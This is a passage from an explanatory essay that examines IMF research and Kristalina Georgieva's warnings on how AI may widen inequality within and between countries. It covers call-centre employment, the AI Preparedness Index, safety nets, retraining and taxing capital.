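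If AI helps novices catch up with veterans, it would narrow gaps within an occupation, whereas the IMF's result concerns gaps between occupations. The IMF's model cannot capture this narrowing because it treats everyone at the same income level alike. Both effects can occur together. A lawyer may pull further ahead of a support worker while support workers become more alike.

Less experienced workers also gain less from catching up if their occupation is shrinking. Customer support resembles the clerical work that the IMF considers easy to replace, and the staff note says call centres may lose jobs. An assistant that makes a new employee nearly as good as an experienced one may lead the employer to pay less for experience or hire fewer people. The staff note adds that firms which use AI well may pay more than their competitors, which would widen pay gaps within an occupation again. The experiment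 is good evidence that AI can spread skill, but it does not show that less skilled workers' pay will rise as a result.

### Who owns the capital

The forecast is firmest on wealth inequality, which depends largely on who owns the assets that gain from AI. Rockall and colleagues found that high earners in the United Kingdom have far more wealth than others and hold a larger proportion of it in assets such as company shares. In their model, only 10 percent of households can invest in capital, a figure they chose so that the model would match the actual concentration of income and wealth.

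Ownership could become broader than that. Many British employees have pensions whose value depends on the stock market, so they would share in an AI boom, though those with guaranteed pensions would not. Returns might also rise less than the model implies. Cazzaniga and colleagues note that profitable AI firms could attract money from poorer countries, which would push down interest rates and capital income in rich ones.

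The simulations leave out any change in taxes, benefits or property rights over AI. The staff note acknowledges this and says that such policy choices will shape who gains. The omission is consistent with Georgieva's warning, which was about what would happen if governments did nothing.

### Has income started to shift from labour to capital?

In her October 2026 post, Georgieva wrote that AI "could reduce labor income, increase inequality, and erode the tax base". "Could" is appropriate because the IMF's figures for a falling labour share come from an assumption based on the past and from a simulation. Even a measured fall would not prove that AI was the cause, since trade, profit margins and weaker unions can also reduce the labour share. Economists would need to show that it fell more where firms used more AI.

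More recently, Fan and Nguyen (2026) used data from January 2025 to February 2026 to estimate the value of the time AI saves. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, they put it at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of GDP. They also found that AI use in developing economies remained largely confined to a small group of professionals, which fits the view that the benefits reach well-paid workers first, at least in those countries.

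Time saved with AI does not automatically become income. A professional who finishes early may take on more clients, go home, or find that the firm needs fewer colleagues. Only the last of these clearly moves income from labour to capital, and data on AI use do not show which one happened.

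## Poorer countries, preparedness and the policies she asks for

Georgieva expects AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, although poor countries have the fewest exposed jobs. Fewer exposed jobs also mean less work for AI to speed up, and these countries may miss even those gains if they lack electricity, internet access or people who can use the tools. They could also lose income if investors move money to AI firms in rich countries or foreign companies stop buying services such as call centres from them.

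### How the IMF estimates the gap

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, assume that AI raises a country's productivity in proportion to three things multiplied together:

productivity gain ∝ exposure × preparedness × access

Preparedness is a country's score on the AI Preparedness Index, the IMF's measure of readiness to adopt AI. Access is the country's ability to obtain chips, data and computing power. In the main scenarios, every country has full access.

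In the part of the economy that does not trade abroad, mostly services and construction, poor preparedness holds low-income countries back more than low exposure does. Exposure is 0.67 in the United States and 0.47 in low-income countries, while preparedness is 0.77 in the United States and 0.35 in low-income countries. Low-income countries therefore get (0.47 × 0.35) ÷ (0.67 × 0.77), or about 32 percent, of the American productivity gain. If they were as well prepared as the United States, they would get 70 percent.

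Cerutti and colleagues then put these gains into the IMF's model of the world economy. On optimistic assumptions about AI, output after ten years is 5.4 percent higher in the United States than it would otherwise be, 3.5 percent higher in China and 2.7 percent higher in low-income countries. On cautious assumptions, the figures are 1.8, 1.2 and 0.9 percent. All of them gain, but the United States gains about twice as much as low-income countries. World output rises by nearly 4 percent in the optimistic case. That is less than the half a percentage point a year Georgieva suggested in October 2026, which adds up to about 5 percent over a decade.

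In a further scenario, export controls and shortages halve the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging markets other than China. Those countries lose about one percentage point of output, and the American gain is more than three times that of low-income countries. In another scenario, poorer countries match the best-prepared members of their own group, and the gap narrows but does not close.

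The model is useful for comparing policies, but it is weak evidence that the gap will widen. Its economists assumed that gains rise in step with preparedness and did not estimate this from countries that had adopted AI. If people can get much of the benefit from a chatbot on a cheap phone, the model exaggerates the gap. The World Trade Organization also concluded in its 2025 report that AI could raise world output by 12 to 13 percent by 2040 and still widen the gap between countries if governments do nothing, according to Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy*.

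The evidence on capital is more mixed. Cazzaniga and colleagues suggest that profitable AI firms could draw money out of poorer countries. In the 2025 model, by contrast, rich countries' currencies weaken, their exports rise and their current accounts improve, so on balance they take in less money from abroad or send more out. But the model has no foreign ownership of firms, so it leaves out cases such as a wealthy Brazilian selling local shares to buy American ones. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, told a panel in Bangkok that AI could increase global imbalances because it needs so much investment, AsiaOne reported.

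### Are call centres moving back?

Cazzaniga and colleagues give call centres as an example of work that could return to rich countries. AI would replace the staff in an emerging market, and the work would then move closer to the customer, though the jobs need not move with it. For example, an American company that replaces its agents in Manila with a chatbot stops paying Filipino wages and instead pays a software supplier, perhaps an American one.

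*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data company Revelio Labs in October 2026, puts the number of call-centre workers worldwide 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show employment lower than a year earlier. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment moved in line with other office work until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing.

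The timing fits AI as a cause but does not prove it. The decline started in rich countries, which also counts against the idea that jobs are moving back there. If American and European companies were bringing the work home to human agents, employment in those countries should have risen.

The industry is still growing in the Philippines. According to its trade association, employment rose from 1.62 million in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025 (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). The association expects slower growth of 2.8 percent in 2026. Its president said the increase "counters the common notion that AI brings about job displacement".

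The figures don't support a conclusion that strong. They cover accounting, personnel work and other office services as well as call centres, and they come from a body that promotes the industry. Revenue grew by 6.9 percent and employment by about 4 percent, so revenue per worker rose by roughly 3 percent. The economist JC Punongbayan points out in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) that companies may have cut some jobs while adding others, and that they might have hired more people without AI. The wider outsourcing industry has also lowered its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, though Punongbayan thinks this is partly because the old target was too ambitious.

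The two sets of figures can both be right. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reported in August that overseas call-centre employment was still rising fast. Companies may be cutting call-centre jobs overall while sending more of the remaining work to cheaper countries. If so, the Philippines has a growing share of a shrinking industry, which can support employment for some years but not indefinitely. The more immediate threat may be political pressure to return work to the United States. Punongbayan mentions the Keep Call Centers in America Bill in Congress and proposals from the US communications regulator.

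Revelio Labs also followed people who left call centres in middle-income countries. Only 10.8 percent of those who moved reached technical support, software or similar jobs, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

### Where AI could help poorer countries catch up

AI might also narrow the gap, because the skills it supplies are scarcest in poor countries. A program that helps nurses diagnose patients is more useful in a clinic without a doctor than in a teaching hospital. Cazzaniga and colleagues make this argument for medicine and for schools that lack qualified teachers, where software could adapt lessons to each pupil. They add that AI could help farmers predict yields and spot pests, and help lenders assess people with no credit history. With enough investment, poorer countries might win new kinds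 of work from abroad.

Their strongest precedent involves older technology. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, Namibia, Peru, Zambia and Uganda were able to get financial aid to people quickly because they already had digital systems for doing so. The countries that most need AI to stand in for doctors and teachers often have the weakest electricity supply and internet connections, so the hopeful case depends on the same investment as the IMF's main forecast.

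### What the AI Preparedness Index measures

Cazzaniga and colleagues built the index to compare how ready countries are to adopt AI, whether or not they can invent it. They scored 125 countries, and the IMF has since extended the index to 174. It covers four areas: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics.

Each area contains several indicators, which the IMF rescales from 0 for the lowest country to 1 for the highest:

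score = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Suppose internet access ranges from 10 percent of the population in the worst-connected country to 100 percent in the best. A country with 55 percent then scores (55 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10) = 0.5. The IMF takes the simple average of the indicators in each area, and then the simple average of the four areas. Here are two invented countries:

| | Digital infrastructure | Human capital and labour policies | Innovation and integration | Regulation and ethics | Index |
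|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Country B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.60 |

They get the same result, although few people in Country B may be able to get online. Cazzaniga and colleagues say in the staff note that skills and infrastructure are of limited use without each other, but a simple average lets a high score in one make up for a low score in the other. A geometric mean (the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together) would lower Country B's result to 0.53 because its scores are uneven. Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can hide weaknesses. They tried weighting the indicators statistically and got nearly identical results, but that method also adds the scores for the four areas together.

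The rescaling makes ratios unreliable too. Citing the index, Georgieva wrote in October 2026 that advanced economies are "three times better equipped in digital infrastructure" than low-income countries. In the internet example, a country with 40 percent access scores 0.33 and one with full access scores 1, so the second has three times the score with only two and a half times the access.

A country can score high on the index without protecting workers who lose their jobs well, because social protection is only part of one of the four areas. If that area had five indicators, a country that fell from 0.8 to 0 on social protection would lose 0.04 from its total. The United States scores higher than any other region in the 2025 model, yet most American states pay unemployment benefits for no more than 26 weeks, which is short for a rich country.

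The IMF uses the index to set priorities for each country. It says poorer countries should start with digital infrastructure and skills, because new laws and research grants achieve little where people can't get online. Richer ones should concentrate on innovation and regulation. Cazzaniga and colleagues support this order with correlations. In low-income countries, infrastructure and skills correlate with the size of the digital sector, while in advanced economies regulation has the strongest correlation. It is uncertain which causes which, since a large technology industry may lead governments to write better rules.

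### Safety nets and retraining

Georgieva wants governments to keep unemployment insurance and other traditional safety nets, and to expand retraining for people whose jobs AI takes over. She also wants employers to stay free to hire the people they need, which implies protecting workers' incomes more than their particular jobs.

The best IMF evidence for this comes from industrial robots. In *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2024) compared American local labour markets between 2000 and 2007. Where robots spread, wages fell about two-thirds less in states with generous unemployment insurance than in other states, probably because people had time to find a suitable job. Employment fell by similar amounts in both. Robots also raised poverty slightly, mostly in states with low cash assistance. Generous states may differ in other ways that protect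 wages. Robots also replaced mainly manual workers, whereas AI threatens office staff, who may have more savings.

Brollo and colleagues also simulated a rapid wave of automation. Raising benefits temporarily while unemployment was high worked better than raising them permanently, which discouraged people from looking for work. Adding retraining reduced unemployment further. They advised against an unconditional income for everyone for now, because existing safety nets in most rich countries offer more protection at lower cost.

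Almost half of the unemployed in advanced economies receive unemployment insurance, but very few do in most other countries, largely because so many people there work informally, without a contract or payroll taxes. Governments in those countries rely on cash transfers instead. A clerk who loses an office job may also end up in informal work, without unemployment insurance. In Brazil, about 20 percent of workers who switched from exposed to less exposed occupations also moved into informal work, a share that Cazzaniga and colleagues consider low.

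Whether retraining works depends heavily on the programme. Brollo and colleagues cite a study of American courses that prepared people for jobs in particular industries, such as health care and transport. Participants earned 14 to 38 percent more in the year after they finished, and the gains lasted. The effects of these targeted courses are large, but they do not show what would happen if millions of displaced clerks competed for the same vacancies.

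They also cite a less encouraging study by Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024). It found that when a technology needs very specific skills, as computers did, economies adapt mainly as young people enter the new occupations, because older workers seldom switch. If AI also closes off entry-level jobs, as Georgieva now fears, young people will find it harder to enter those occupations. Brollo and colleagues suggest comparing retraining for older workers with alternatives such as early retirement.

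On training in the Philippines, Punongbayan asks, "upskill into what?" He wants the government to pay for training only where employers have shown a need, and to judge that training by whether trainees find work, keep it and earn more. Georgieva calls for more training without setting such a test.

### Taxing AI and capital

Georgieva says tax systems should neither favour nor impede automation excessively. Brollo and colleagues found that some countries, including Germany, the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore, tax investment in software and computers more lightly than investment in buildings. That encourages companies to replace workers even when the savings are small. Most countries, especially developing ones, do the opposite, which may slow useful investment.

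Brollo and colleagues advise against a special tax on AI because officials would struggle to separate software that replaces workers from software that helps them, and companies could move their AI abroad. In their simulations, a temporary tax on automation improved welfare when displaced workers faced a very slow and costly return to work, but reduced it when the disruption was modest. They say the case for a tax grows stronger if AI disrupts work more than earlier automation did.

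They would rather raise general taxes on capital income, which have fallen around the world for decades. Suppose a country has a national income of 100, of which 60 is wages taxed at 30 percent and 40 is capital income taxed at 20 percent. The government collects 26. If 5.5 moves from wages to capital, as in the staff note's simulations, it collects 25.45. But if AI also makes the economy 10 percent larger, revenue rises to about 28. The risk to revenue is therefore greatest where AI shifts income to capital without much growth. Even with growth, the government collects a smaller share of national income, while more people may need its help.

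### Rules for AI companies

In Bangkok, Georgieva backed self-regulation by the AI industry, but she also warned that without safeguards "the risks may exceed the opportunities", and that society may still lack the ethical foundation it needs. She wanted involvement from the governments of countries with the largest AI sectors, including the United States, China and India, and of countries in the AI supply chain.

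Most low-income countries belong to neither group. She says they have the most to lose from being unprepared, but this arrangement would give them little say. On the same panel, she also said that people everywhere need electricity, digital infrastructure and "adequate regulation" to benefit, which fits poorly with self-regulation. The staff note had recommended global principles backed by national laws.

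### Who can pay, and who has acted

Poor countries would have to pay for cables, power stations, schools and cash transfers before AI brings in any extra revenue. Georgieva acknowledges that "with debt already high, policymakers will need to make hard choices." For sub-Saharan Africa, she suggests attracting private investors with targeted subsidies and guarantees, which cost less at first but leave the government liable if a project fails. Cazzaniga and colleagues advise low-income countries to spend their limited money on projects with high returns. That may favour a fibre-optic cable over unemployment insurance, whose benefits are harder to price.

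Delay is also harmful. Brollo and colleagues simulated two developing economies hit by the same automation. Unemployment was markedly lower in the one that could afford a larger response and began retraining after two and a half years than in the one that spent less and waited five years.

Campaigners such as Oxfam and Human Rights Watch argue that the IMF's own loans make this spending harder, because their conditions push governments to cut budgets. The IMF replies that countries usually turn to it after they have run short of money, and that many of its programmes set a minimum for social spending. That minimum can protect existing schools and cash transfers, but it helps less with a new retraining scheme, because the extra spending must fit within the programme's budget limits. The criticism is therefore reasonable when applied to the policies Georgieva recommends for AI, even if a country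 would have had to make deeper cuts without the loan.

There is little sign that governments have changed course because of her advice. Singapore pays for adults to train throughout their working lives, but it was already doing so when IMF staff cited it as an example in 2024. The United States has moved the other way on tax. A 2017 law let companies deduct the full cost of software and computers at once, but the deduction began to shrink in 2023. In July 2025 Congress restored it in full and made it permanent. In her October post, Georgieva offers countries policy advice, training for officials and, "when necessary, financial support within our core macroeconomic mandate". These are the IMF's usual tools, and it is unclear whether any IMF loan has yet paid for unemployment insurance or retraining in response to AI.
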